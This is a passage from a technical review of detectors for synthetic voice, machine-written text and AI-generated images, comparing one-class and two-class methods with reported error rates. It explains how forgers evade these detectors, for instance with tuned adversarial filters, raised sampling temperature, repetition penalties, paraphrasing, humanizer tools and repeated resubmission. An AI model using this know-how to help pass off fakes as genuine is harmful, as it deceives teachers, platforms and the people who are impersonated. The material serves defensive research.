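The 2019 edition is still a common source of training data. Its training set has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from six programs. Its test set has 7,355 genuine recordings and 63,882 fakes from 13 programs, 11 of which are absent from the training data. In-the-Wild is a harder test, with 19,963 genuine and 11,816 fake clips of 54 celebrities and politicians, gathered from public sources.

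### The equal error rate

Voice researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the share of fakes a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. In the earlier example, three fakes scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine items scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 misses one fake in three and wrongly flags one genuine item in three, so the EER is 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

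Like the AUC, the EER doesn't account for how rare fakes are. Computing it also means choosing the threshold from the test scores, which an operator can't do. When a forger disguises the fakes, the threshold moves to keep the two error rates equal, which spreads the added errors over misses and false alarms. An operator who kept the old threshold would have no more false alarms than before but would miss a larger share of the fakes than the new EER suggests.

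### One-class softmax

A two-class network trained with the softmax loss function tends to place genuine recordings in one direction and fakes in the opposite direction. Both groups become compact, but a fake from a new program won't necessarily land among the old ones. In *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020) proposed a loss that makes only the genuine group compact.

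Their network turns a recording into 256 numbers, rescaled to form an arrow *x* of length 1. Training also learns an arrow *w*, of the same length, that points to the centre of genuine speech. The score *s* = *w* · *x* is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 at the centre and −1 on the opposite side, so a high score here means genuine. The loss for one recording is

log(1 + *e*^(*α*(*m*₀ − *s*))) if it is genuine, and

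log(1 + *e*^(*α*(*s* − *m*₁))) if it is fake,

and training minimises the average over all recordings. Zhang and colleagues set *α* = 20, *m*₀ = 0.9 and *m*₁ = 0.2.

The margin *m*₀ pulls genuine recordings to within about 26 degrees of the centre, the angle whose cosine is 0.9. A genuine recording has a loss of 0.31 at a score of 0.95 and 2.13 at a score of 0.8. The margin *m*₁ pushes fakes at least 78 degrees away from the centre. A fake has a loss of 6.0 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at a score of 0, so fakes can scatter over the rest of the space without forming a group.

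This design is only partly one-class, because the network trains on almost nine fakes for every genuine recording. Without the fakes, the network could minimise the loss by giving every recording the same output *w*. The fakes force it to learn which features distinguish real speech from synthetic speech, so what it classifies as genuine still depends on the programs that made the fakes.

On the 2019 test data, the EER was 4.69% with ordinary softmax, 3.26% with a two-class loss that applies one margin to both classes, and 2.19% with one-class softmax. More than half of the improvement came from adding the margin. Much of the gain was on the hardest attack, A17, where the error fell from 23.48% with ordinary softmax to 9.22% with one-class softmax. On the other 12 attacks, one-class softmax did better than ordinary softmax on seven and worse on five.

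Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-class network, then used a one-class support vector machine to draw a closed boundary around its representations of genuine recordings. The combination had an EER of 4.44%, hardly better than softmax alone. The closed boundary helped more when training also shaped the space it lay in.

### How much the one-class loss adds

Speakers differ, so their genuine recordings may form several groups rather than one. *SAMO* (Ding, Zhang and Duan, 2022) gives each of the 20 training speakers a separate centre. Training pulls genuine recordings towards their own speaker's centre and pushes fakes away from the nearest centre. With the same network for all three methods, the average EER over three training runs was 1.74% for softmax, 1.25% for one-class softmax and 1.09% for SAMO.

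These differences are small compared with the effect of other choices. The best of the three softmax runs had an error of 1.25%, as good as the average for one-class softmax. Recomputing SAMO's centres every ten passes through the training data, instead of every three, raised its error to 2.36%.

*One-Class Learning with Adaptive Centroid Shift for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2024) tested the same idea on a much stronger network. It started from XLS-R, a speech model pretrained on about 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in 128 languages, and changed little except the loss. On the 2021 contest's deepfake data, the EER was 3.14% with an ordinary two-class loss, 2.48% with one-class softmax and 2.19% with a loss whose centre is the average of genuine recordings only. The paper gives a single figure for each loss, so the spread between runs is unknown.

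That spread can be large. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training objectives over 113 runs and found that the random starting point of training changed the EER more than the objective did. One objective had so little weight that it almost duplicated ordinary training, yet its average EER was 30.7% from one starting point and 57.5% from another. The study did not test one-class softmax or SAMO. Its training was also brief and left the detectors weak, which probably exaggerates the spread. Still, a gain of half a percentage point from one run per loss is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

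### Training on real speech alone

Coletta, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Localization for Speech Deepfakes via Feature Pyramid Matching*, trained a detector without any fakes. They avoided the problem of identical outputs by giving the network a specific task. A "teacher" network first learns to tell 921 speakers apart, and a "student" network then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal activity on genuine speech. The student copies the teacher less accurately on synthetic speech, and the size of the mismatch is the anomaly score. A map of the mismatches shows an analyst which moments and frequencies look wrong.

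The real-speech-only detector was trained on the 2019 contest's genuine recordings and compared with RawNet2, an older two-class detector that also trained on the contest's fakes. RawNet2 did better on the contest's own test data, with an equal error rate (EER) of 10.6% against 15.6%. On In-the-Wild, the real-speech-only detector did better, with an EER of 5.7% against RawNet2's 40.9%.

The 5.7% depends on calibration, which rescales the scores using a small set of recordings. Without it, the EER was 11.3%. The paper describes these recordings as real speech in one place and as representing the test data in another. RawNet2 is also a weak baseline. Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, trained a modern two-class detector, built on XLS-R, on the same contest's data, and it scored 11.0% on In-the-Wild.

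Coletta and colleagues also trained on a single voice, the audiobook reader Linda Johnson's. Without calibration, the detector's EER on three sets of fakes of that voice was 2.4%, 0.0% and 13.3%. This fits the idea that a narrower class is easier to enclose. But another one-class detector, which used the loss of Kim and colleagues without any fakes, had EERs of 46.9%, 39.8% and 29.7% on the same voice. All the genuine recordings came from one collection, so the better detector may also have learned how that collection sounds.

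### Comparing a clip with the claimed speaker

If the claimed speaker is known, a detector can compare the clip with reference recordings of that person, as the video detectors for public figures do. *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) did this with existing speaker verification networks, which are trained only on genuine speech. Each network turns a recording into a list of numbers, and the score is the highest similarity between the clip and any reference recording. Across three collections, the best of these detectors averaged an EER of 15%, against 25% for the best two-class detector.

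Two years later, *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2024) replaced the verification networks with general audio models, without training anything. The best of these, BEATs, was pretrained on many kinds of sound and had an EER of 1.62% on In-the-Wild. Five reference recordings per speaker were enough for an AUC above 0.9.

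Another version works at the level of speech sounds. Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, split each recording into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and compare each one with the same phoneme in 100 reference recordings. For phoneme *i*, with features *fᵢ*, the distance is

*dᵢ* = min (1 − cos(*fᵢ*, *f*)),

where the minimum runs over every reference example *f* of that phoneme. The average of the distances is the suspicion score. An analyst can see which sounds were wrong. In one fake of Donald Trump, two vowels were furthest from the reference recordings. However, the average EER over four collections was 23.6%, slightly worse than the 21.4% of a baseline that used the same encoder on whole recordings.

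The table compares EERs without any attack. AASIST is a two-class network, and the SAMO detector uses the same network with SAMO's loss.

| Detector | Trains on fakes | Uses reference recordings | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | yes | no | 0.8% | 43.0% |
| SAMO | yes | no | 0.9% | 46.9% |
| Alavi, two-class on XLS-R | yes | no | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| Coletta and colleagues, calibrated | no | no | 15.6% | 5.7% |
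| Salvi and colleagues, phonemes | no | yes | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| Pianese and colleagues, XLS-R | no | yes | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| Pianese and colleagues, BEATs | no | yes | 2.7% | 1.6% |

SAMO failed on In-the-Wild as badly as the two-class network it was built on, so clustering genuine speech tightly did not help on recordings from a new source. The choice of pretrained encoder mattered much more. When Pianese and colleagues kept the comparison rule fixed and varied the encoder, the EER on In-the-Wild ranged from 1.6% with BEATs to 38.5% with AudioCLIP, another general model.

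The 1.6% is probably too optimistic. The genuine clips in In-the-Wild average under four seconds, with about 370 per speaker, so many must come from the same speech or interview. Pianese and colleagues compared genuine clips with other genuine clips of the same speaker, often recorded in the same room with the same microphone. An encoder trained on all kinds of sounds could match those recording conditions as well as the voice.

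### Ordinary damage

Telephones and apps compress speech with codecs, programs that discard part of the sound. This damages genuine and fake recordings alike, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) separates the effects of codecs and fakes for one detector on the latest contest data. The detector's EER ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs, but from 0.48% to 7.74% across attacks.

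Newer codecs that rebuild speech with a neural network weaken detectors more, perhaps because genuine speech that has passed through one resembles synthetic speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector, built on the largest version of XLS-R, had an EER of 1.01% on the original recordings and an average of 51.2% after codec compression.

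Analysing speech sounds separately seems to help against noise. When Salvi and colleagues added faint random noise, the average EER of their phoneme detector did not rise, while that of the whole-recording baseline rose by 6.7 points. The baseline still had the lower error on the ASVspoof 2019 data, at about 20.5% against 26.0%, because its error was much lower before the noise was added. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Alavi tested noise suppression, which phones and meeting software apply to live speech.

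### Adversarial filters

*Malafide* (2023) introduced an attack that suits speech well. The forger passes the fake through a short filter, which replaces each sound sample with a weighted sum of its neighbours:

*yₜ* = Σ *hₖ xₜ₋ₖ*.

This changes the balance of frequencies, much as an equaliser does. The forger tunes the weights *hₖ* until a particular detector accepts the fakes, and the same filter then works on other recordings. With 257 weights and 16,000 samples per second, the filter spans about 16 milliseconds of sound. Among detectors the paper's filters were not tuned against, one with a pretrained speech encoder resisted them completely, but RawNet2 was always vulnerable.

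ASVspoof 5, the fifth edition of the contest, includes such filters. Its data cover about 2,000 speakers and 32 attacks (*ASVspoof 5*, 2025). Seven attacks in the test data add Malafide, a second kind of filter called Malacopula, or both to existing fakes (*ASVspoof 5*, 2024). Wang, Delgado and colleagues (*ASVspoof 5*, 2026) review the results of 53 teams and conclude that detection got worse under adversarial attacks and neural compression.

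The best detectors now catch these filters. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own detector, reports that it catches 15 of the 16 test attacks at least 99.9% of the time, including both kinds of filter. The contest's filters are fixed, and nobody tuned them against this detector, so the result measures how well it resists attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

Alavi's attack is adaptive, tuning a new filter against each detector with full knowledge of that detector's parameters. The table compares the attack with ordinary damage for the two-class detector built on XLS-R.

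| Recordings | EER |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.5% |
| ASVspoof 2019, three unfamiliar codecs | 1.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 1.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, adaptive filter on the fakes | 14.0% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.0% |
| In-the-Wild, adaptive filter on the fakes | 37.2% |

The attack may look stronger than it would be in practice, because Alavi set no limit on how much the filter could change the sound. *Malafide* had found that longer filters distort the voice so much that speaker verification rejects it. Half of Alavi's attacks used filters with 1,025 weights, and Alavi did not check whether the filtered fakes still sounded like the person.

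Training against filters that adapt to the detector lowered the EER on attacked In-the-Wild clips to 27.8%, but raised the EER on unattacked clips from 11.0% to 13.1%. Training against adversarial noise made the detector more vulnerable to filters on In-the-Wild, with an EER of 44.9%. Serrano and colleagues had similarly found that adversarial training for detecting faked faces did not carry over to new data.

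In a separate validation test, when training stopped mattered as much as the defence. On fakes from unfamiliar programs, the ordinary detector's equal error rate (EER) under attack was 47.4% with the usual stopping rule and 18.3% when Alavi chose the stopping point using other unfamiliar programs.

### The one-class part under attack

No published study seems to have compared one-class and two-class voice detectors under attack, so the evidence for one-class softmax and SAMO concerns unfamiliar synthesis programs, not forgers who know the detector. Such a comparison would have to use the same encoder and stopping rule for both types of detector, since a difference in either could hide the effect of the loss.

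One-class detectors may share the weaknesses of two-class detectors built on the same encoder. Alavi retrained the XLS-R detector in several ways and attacked each version with the filter tuned against the original. On nine of these versions, the old filter raised the EER by about 40% to 90% as much as a newly tuned filter did. The versions shared an encoder and most of their training data, as the two-class and one-class detectors of Kim and colleagues do. However, they were all two-class, so this is only indirect evidence.

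The closed region around genuine speech is also defined in the network's output space, not in the space of sounds. Fakes may be 78 degrees from the centre, but the loss doesn't limit how far a small change in the sound can move them. The networks of Béthune and colleagues have such a limit built in, so they can guarantee a minimum AUC.

Detectors that use reference recordings have a more specific problem, because voice cloning aims to reproduce what they measure. A better clone is harder for them to detect even if its maker knows nothing about them. *Malacopula* (2024) tunes a filter so that a speaker verification system scores a fake as more similar to the target speaker. The filter made three such systems more vulnerable, including two it had not been tuned against.

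The filter left other traces, however. Listeners' typical quality ratings fell from between 3 and 4 to between 1 and 2, and the paper reports that detectors of synthetic speech easily caught the filtered fakes. A forger facing both a reference comparison and a general detector would have to fool both with the same recording. ASVspoof 5 includes an attack of this kind, A30, which adds both filters to one fake. A30 was among the hardest attacks for the detector in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) to separate from genuine speech.

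## Machine-written text

Text carries no trace of a camera, scanner or voice, so a detector has only the words to examine. The forger usually wants to pass off a language model's output as human writing, and can replace every word while keeping the meaning. An attacker who edits pixels under a cap on brightness changes doesn't have that freedom. One-class detectors for videos, satellite images and scans draw a boundary around genuine content, but the largest one-class study of text draws it around machine writing and treats human writing as the anomaly.

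### Why enclose the machine class

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that human writing has no common pattern for a detector to draw a boundary around. Authors and genres differ widely, and any training collection covers only a small part of them, while machine text comes from a few families of models with similar writing patterns.

To support this, they used an encoder to turn texts into lists of numbers and measured the average distance between pairs. In the DeepFake collection, two machine texts were 0.30 apart, two human texts 0.47 apart, and a human and a machine text 1.60 apart. In RAID, a benchmark that includes disguised machine text, the corresponding distances were 0.19, 0.87 and 0.79. Two human texts in RAID were further apart, on average, than a human text and a machine text, so a region wide enough for human writing would also include machine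 writing. The encoder had already been trained contrastively, which may explain part of this pattern.

They also prove a theorem about two-class detectors. Let *P* be the distribution of human texts in the training data and *P̂* the distribution of all human writing. The quantity

*D* = Σ *P̂*(*x*)² / *P*(*x*) − 1

is 0 when the two agree and grows when the training data neglect some kinds of writing. The theorem states that some two-class detector comes within Δ of the best possible loss in training but misses the best possible loss on real text by about *q*(*D* + 1)Δ or more, where *q* is the share of human texts. Suppose that half of all human writing supplies 99% of the training examples and the other half supplies 1%. Then *D* is about 24, and with *q* = 0.5 the shortfall on real text is more than 12 times the shortfall in training. But the theorem shows only that such a bad detector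 exists. It does not show that training would produce it, or that a one-class detector would do better.

### Three ways to draw the region

Zeng and colleagues tried three training objectives. The first, DeepSVDD, is the one the satellite detector Sat-SVDD uses, with the classes swapped. Training gathers machine texts around a fixed centre, and the detector classifies a text far from that centre as human.

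The second, HRN, trains one network for each family of language models to give that family's texts a high score *f*, and averages the scores. For each text it minimises

−log(1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*))) + 0.1 · ‖∇*f*‖¹².

Without the second term, the network could give every text an enormous score. That term penalises steepness, and the power of 12 makes it act almost like a cap. The penalty is 0.007 at a steepness of 0.8 and 13 at a steepness of 1.5. Unlike the hard cap in the networks of Béthune and colleagues, a penalty in training does not guarantee a limit on steepness.

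The third objective trains a classifier to tell the language models apart and uses its raw outputs *fᵢ*, one for each model, to compute an energy:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σ *e*^*fᵢ*(*x*).

If a text clearly resembles one model's writing, one output is large, such as 27, and the energy is about −27. If there are eight models and all outputs are 0, the energy is −log 8, or about −2. Training pushes the energy of machine texts below −27 and that of human texts above −2, so the detector classifies high-energy texts as human.

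None of the three main detectors is purely one-class, because all of them add a contrastive loss that uses human texts, and the energy objective uses them again. The table gives results on DeepFake (27 language models, ten domains), M4 (eight models, nine languages) and RAID (11 models, 11 genres). The error columns give the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, as the paper defines it. The two-class head is an ordinary classifier, and DeTeCtive is a strong earlier detector trained on both classes.

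| Detector | DeepFake AUC | DeepFake error | M4 AUC | M4 error | RAID AUC | RAID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class head | 0.890 | 75.8% | 0.846 | 83.2% | 0.845 | 83.5% |
| DeTeCtive | 0.956 | 16.1% | 0.931 | 52.4% | 0.851 | 74.3% |
| DeepSVDD | 0.983 | 8.9% | 0.964 | 18.2% | 0.947 | 38.3% |
| HRN | 0.970 | 4.4% | 0.964 | 24.9% | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Energy | 0.976 | 12.3% | 0.962 | 10.7% | 0.936 | 28.3% |

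The error columns may not measure the same thing in every row. On RAID, the three one-class versions have almost the same accuracy, between 98.5% and 98.7%, but F1 scores of 70.0, 67.7 and 99.4. This pattern would arise if human texts are rare in the test and the scores treat them as the class to be detected for the first two versions, but treat machine texts as that class for the energy version. In that case, 38.3% is the share of machine texts that DeepSVDD misses when it wrongly flags 5% of human texts, and 28.3% is the share of human texts that the energy version wrongly flags when it catches 95% of machine texts. Both error rates would be serious in practice. The AUC does not depend on which class is treated as the one to be detected.

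The clearest test of the idea left out the contrastive loss and trained DeepSVDD on one class alone. On DeepFake, training on machine text gave an AUC of 0.938, and training on human text gave 0.696. So human writing in general is hard to enclose, at least with this method. The model trained only on machine text also beat the two-class head (0.890), but not DeTeCtive (0.956).

On test texts from domains absent from the training data, the three versions had AUCs of 0.960 to 0.980, compared with 0.765 for DeTeCtive. On texts from unfamiliar language models, their AUCs were 0.902 to 0.952, compared with 0.843 for DeTeCtive. So the one-class objectives seem to help with unfamiliar content, as they did for some voice detectors. But Zeng and colleagues did not compare their detectors with the best commercial ones. The "GPTZero" they tested, which had an AUC of 0.593 on DeepFake, is an open-source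 program of that name.

### A narrower machine class

Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSVDD separately on each of DeepFake's ten domains, and the AUC ranged from 0.971 to 0.995, with an average of 0.981. Training on all ten together gave 0.983. These results do not support the expectation that machine text, if compact in general, is more compact on a single topic.

Student essays are a popular subject for narrow detectors. Corizzo and Leal-Arenas, in *One-Class Learning for AI-Generated Essay Detection*, apply one-class methods to them, and Mitrou (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the University of Athens, does so with essays from an online contest. All the contest essays answered one of seven prompts, on subjects such as driverless cars and the US electoral college. Mitrou broke the essays into word fragments and weighted each short sequence *t* by

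(share of the essay that is *t*) × log(number of essays / number of essays containing *t*),

so that sequences common to all essays count for little. With human and machine essays to train on, an ordinary classifier was 98–99% accurate on essays answering the same prompts. Popular general detectors were a little over 85% accurate on a sample of 200.

Mitrou then supposed that a teacher had no human essays for training, and fitted a one-class support vector machine to the machine essays alone. The test contained only human essays, and the detector's 93% accuracy means that it wrongly flagged 7% of them. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. Mitrou concludes that the detector outperforms general detectors within this dataset, but does not report what share of machine essays it catches, so the comparison is incomplete. On essays that answered other prompts, its results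 varied widely and were usually worse than those of general detectors. Mitrou did not test evasion.

There is better evidence that general detectors can fail on a particular kind of writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used three of them to estimate the share of machine-written sentences in academic papers, on mixtures where the true share was known. Whatever the true share was, RADAR labelled almost everything as machine-written and Fast-DetectGPT labelled only a small portion. A method tailored to the task was much more accurate, but it estimates the share across a whole body of papers and does not classify individual ones.

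### Enclosing one writer

Human writing in general may be too varied to enclose, but one student's essays or one newspaper's reports are much less so. A teacher could measure features of a student's earlier work, such as sentence length and the number of commas, and compare a new essay with them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − μ)),

where *x* is the list of features of the new text, μ their averages in the earlier work and *S* their covariances, which record how much the features vary and which ones rise together. Suppose that sentence length and commas have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, *d* is 2.1, because long sentences usually have many commas. If the sentences are unusually long but the commas unusually few, by the same amounts, *d* is 6.3. As in the model of Obama's movements, the detector responds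 to an unusual combination more than to an unusual value.

The threshold has to grow with the number of features. A single normally distributed feature exceeds a cut-off of 2 only about 5% of the time, but with ten features, about 95% of the student's own texts would exceed it. A careful teacher would set the threshold on essays kept aside, but few students have written enough essays for this.

If a detector learns the region that machine text occupies, a forger can evade it by changing the text enough to fall anywhere outside that region. To evade a model of one writer, the forger has to match that writer's style, which takes a larger change in the worked example with circles. A teacher who knows the student may also notice a change in style.

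But the forger is often the person whose genuine writing the detector uses for comparison. A student has all of the earlier essays in the detector's reference set and can ask a language model to imitate them, so the assumption that an attacker lacks the defender's genuine examples fails completely. It may hold better for a review site that checks whether its own customers wrote the reviews, if the site keeps most of its data private. Published tests of how well a model of one author, journal or review site resists evasion are hard to find, so it remains unclear whether this kind of imitation succeeds.

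### Leaving the machine region

Some detectors enclose machine text without any training, by measuring how predictable it is. Binoculars, one of the best of these "zero-shot" detectors, uses two similar language models, *M*₁ and *M*₂. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, gives its score, which can be written as

*B* = Σ −log *M*₁(*xᵢ*) / Σ (−Σ *M*₁(*w*) log *M*₂(*w*)).

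The top line adds up how unlikely each actual word *xᵢ* is under the first model. The bottom line adds up how unlikely words *w* drawn from the first model's predictions would be under the second. If these average 2.0 and 2.5 per word, the score is 0.8, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 flags the text as machine-written. A forger who raises the first average to 2.4 without changing the second gets a score of 0.96, and the text passes as human.

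One way to do this is to raise the temperature *T*, a setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. The model picks each word with a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the word's raw score. A word that scores 2 points more than another is 7.4 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 1, but only 5.3 times as likely at 1.2. Another setting, the repetition penalty, makes the model less likely to reuse words.

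Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, tested both settings on 500-character posts written like news. The small open language models they used are now well out of date, but few other studies measure both evasion and false alarms on unfamiliar human text. They set every detector to flag about 5% of human posts taken from CNN, then measured how many machine posts it caught. They also tested human articles from the BBC. They trained Electra, a pretrained language network, as a two-class detector on the output of either one language model or a mixture of three.

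| | Electra, mixture | Electra, one model | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine posts caught, no attack | 95% | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Caught at a temperature of 1.2 | 88% | 77% | 54% | 54% |
| Caught with a repetition penalty | 85% | 59% | 89% | 24% |
| Caught after paraphrasing by a model | 94% | 71% | 90% | 45% |
| CNN texts wrongly flagged | 6% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| BBC texts wrongly flagged | 40% | 32% | 10% | 5% |

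Fast-DetectGPT, another zero-shot detector, did by far the worst under attack, as expected of a detector that relies on predictability. None of these attacks used the detector's score, and they only required changing a setting or asking for a paraphrase. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) tested seven detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, and also found that moderate effort in wording the prompt was enough to evade them.

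*Human Texts Are Outliers* tests its detectors against attacks only on the RAID benchmark, which includes machine texts disguised in 11 ways, such as paraphrases, swapped synonyms, misspellings, invisible spaces and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. Zeng and colleagues removed the disguised texts from the training data but not from the test set, so DeepSVDD's AUC of 0.947 is a good result against unfamiliar disguises.

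But they give no separate figure for each disguise. The AUC is an average over the machine texts. If all types of text were equally common, a detector could reach about 0.95 with an AUC of 0.99 on undisguised texts and ten of the disguises but only 0.5 on the eleventh, and a forger would choose that one. RAID's makers also fixed the disguises in advance, and nobody seems to have tuned an attack against the detectors. Because these detectors classify everything far from machine text as human, an attacker might succeed with odd wording that no person would use.

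The region that machine-written text occupies can also shift without any attack. David tested Binoculars on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o4-mini, and four Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts asked for ordinary stories, papers and news articles, with no attempt to evade detection. David concluded that zero-shot detection fails on the newer models. A one-class detector trained on older models' writing faces a similar risk, although Zeng and colleagues' detector did well on two newer datasets, with AUCs of 0.932 and 1.000. The second dataset contained only news summaries by GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

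### Writing that is close to human text

The compactness of machine text may also depend on how people use language models. Most test collections rely on simple requests, such as asking for an article about machine learning. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) include M4 among these collections, and M4 is one of the three that Zeng and colleagues used. For their own collection, Quaremba, Black and colleagues gave six language models tasks that Wikipedia editors use them for, such as continuing a paragraph, summarising an article and making a biased sentence neutral.

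The prompts for the paragraphs included questions about the content and passages retrieved from sources. In English, this raised the overlap of word sequences with the human original from about 0.02 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the 12 detectors tested fell by 10–40% compared with earlier benchmarks. The models had not been asked to evade detection, but the extra context brought their writing closer to the human text. This is the nearest available evidence on how hard it is to produce text that falls within a narrow range of human writing. It suggests that a forger with good examples and source material could get partway there with ordinary prompts.

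Detectors trained on the task-specific texts also worked on generic ones, but detectors trained on generic texts did not work on the task-specific ones. Quaremba and colleagues found that the detectors trained on generic texts had learned superficial traces of machine writing. An anomaly detector fitted to generic machine text would probably have the same weakness.

The BBC row in the table above shows that a detector fitted too closely to one source of human text can wrongly flag another. The Electra detector trained on the mixture resisted evasion best, but it wrongly flagged 40% of BBC articles, compared with 6% of CNN articles, though the two outlets differ mainly in American and British usage. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues suggest a trade-off between resisting evasion and avoiding overfitting to the reference human text. Their evidence comes from a handful of detectors, and GPTZero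 fits the pattern poorly, since it withstood two of the three attacks and wrongly flagged only 10% of BBC articles.

Although Electra is a two-class detector, it behaved much like a model of a single outlet. Its errors on BBC articles would hardly matter to a CNN editor checking submissions, but a social media company could not use the detector.

### The case for general classifiers

Makers of commercial detectors have responded to the variety of human writing by collecting much more of it. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, trains a two-class network in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They search large collections of human text for examples the network wrongly flags, add these and machine-written counterparts to the training data, and train again. They report that this cut false positives on material such as reviews by orders of magnitude.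 Zeng and colleagues hold that limited sampling can't capture human writing, but Pangram samples specifically where its detector makes mistakes.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent comparison at the University of Chicago, supports the approach. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. With a threshold chosen for each genre, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of machine passages from any model. GPTZero and OriginalityAI, two other commercial detectors, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and 2.2% of human passages. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%. These results are optimistic for all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds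 on the same passages they used for testing. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram wrongly flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of machine ones.

Jabarian and Imas then ran every machine passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites machine text to escape detection. *DAMAGE* (2025) notes that companies market such tools mainly to students, and that the tools that make subtle changes are the hardest to notice by eye. GPTZero missed 0.5% of Amazon reviews written by GPT-4.1 before the rewriting and 68% after it. On the same reviews, OriginalityAI's misses rose from 0.8% to 9%, and Pangram's from 0% to 2.5%. Pangram still caught almost all of the longer passages. Pangram is a general two-class detector, and these results are stronger evidence of resistance to evasion than exists for any one-class text detector.

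These results do not settle how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing. David points out that many tests are too small to measure low false positive rates. A test with no false positives in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 150 wrongly flagged essays in every 100,000 that students wrote themselves.

David's own two-class detector uses millions of human documents to set its threshold. It splits a document into overlapping windows and looks up, for each window, the share *p* of human windows of similar length that look at least as suspicious. The document's score is

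−log₁₀(smallest *p*),

so a document whose most suspicious window matches the top 0.1% of human windows scores 3. The final threshold comes from human documents alone, much as for a one-class detector. Together with extra training on borderline cases, this reduced the false positive rate from about 1% to about 0.25% while the detector still caught 90% of machine texts. David concludes that such a detector needs continual recalibration as new language models appear.

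Jabarian and Imas tested one humanizer at its default settings, and it did not adapt its output to Pangram's scores. A forger could rewrite a passage and resubmit it to the detector until the score fell low enough. Jabarian and Imas give an average price of $0.0227 per passage for a Pangram check, so a hundred checks would cost about $2.27.

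## AI-generated images checked by reconstruction

Like the text detectors that Zeng and colleagues trained, a popular group of image detectors draws a boundary around the fake class. Unlike a model of Zelenskyy or of one satellite, each of these detectors accepts pictures of any subject, but it covers only the output of one family of image generators. It needs no training because it uses a component of the generator.

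### Why a generator copies its own images well

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Flux are latent diffusion models. Running a diffusion model on every pixel of a large picture takes a lot of computing, so these models work on a much smaller set of numbers called the latent. An autoencoder's encoder *E* turns a picture into a latent, and its decoder *D* turns the latent that the diffusion model produces into the finished picture.

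Every image such a model generates therefore comes out of the decoder, while a camera image usually contains fine detail that the decoder cannot produce. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the encoder stores their average, and the decoder can only produce pictures in which both are equally bright. A generated picture (100, 100) becomes the latent 100 and comes back as (100, 100), a perfect copy. A photograph (90, 110) also comes back as (100, 100), at a distance of 14.1 from the original.

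*Revisiting Reconstruction-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. The pictures a decoder can produce form a thin surface in the space of all pictures (a line in a plane, in the two-pixel example). Any copy lies on that surface, so the reconstruction error is at least the distance from the original to the nearest point on it. The paper also states a stronger bound, multiplying that distance by √(1 + 1/κ²), where κ measures how unevenly the decoder stretches latents. The two-pixel example contradicts this bound, since κ is 1 there and the bound would be 20. The weaker bound is enough to explain why photographs tend to have larger errors.

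Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, built a detector on this difference. Its score for an image *x* is

Δ(*x*) = min *d*(*x*, *Dᵢ*(*Eᵢ*(*x*))),

where the minimum runs over the autoencoders of several generators. The distance *d* is LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures and matches human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel difference does. Taking the minimum lets one detector cover several families. A low score means fake, the reverse of the usual convention.

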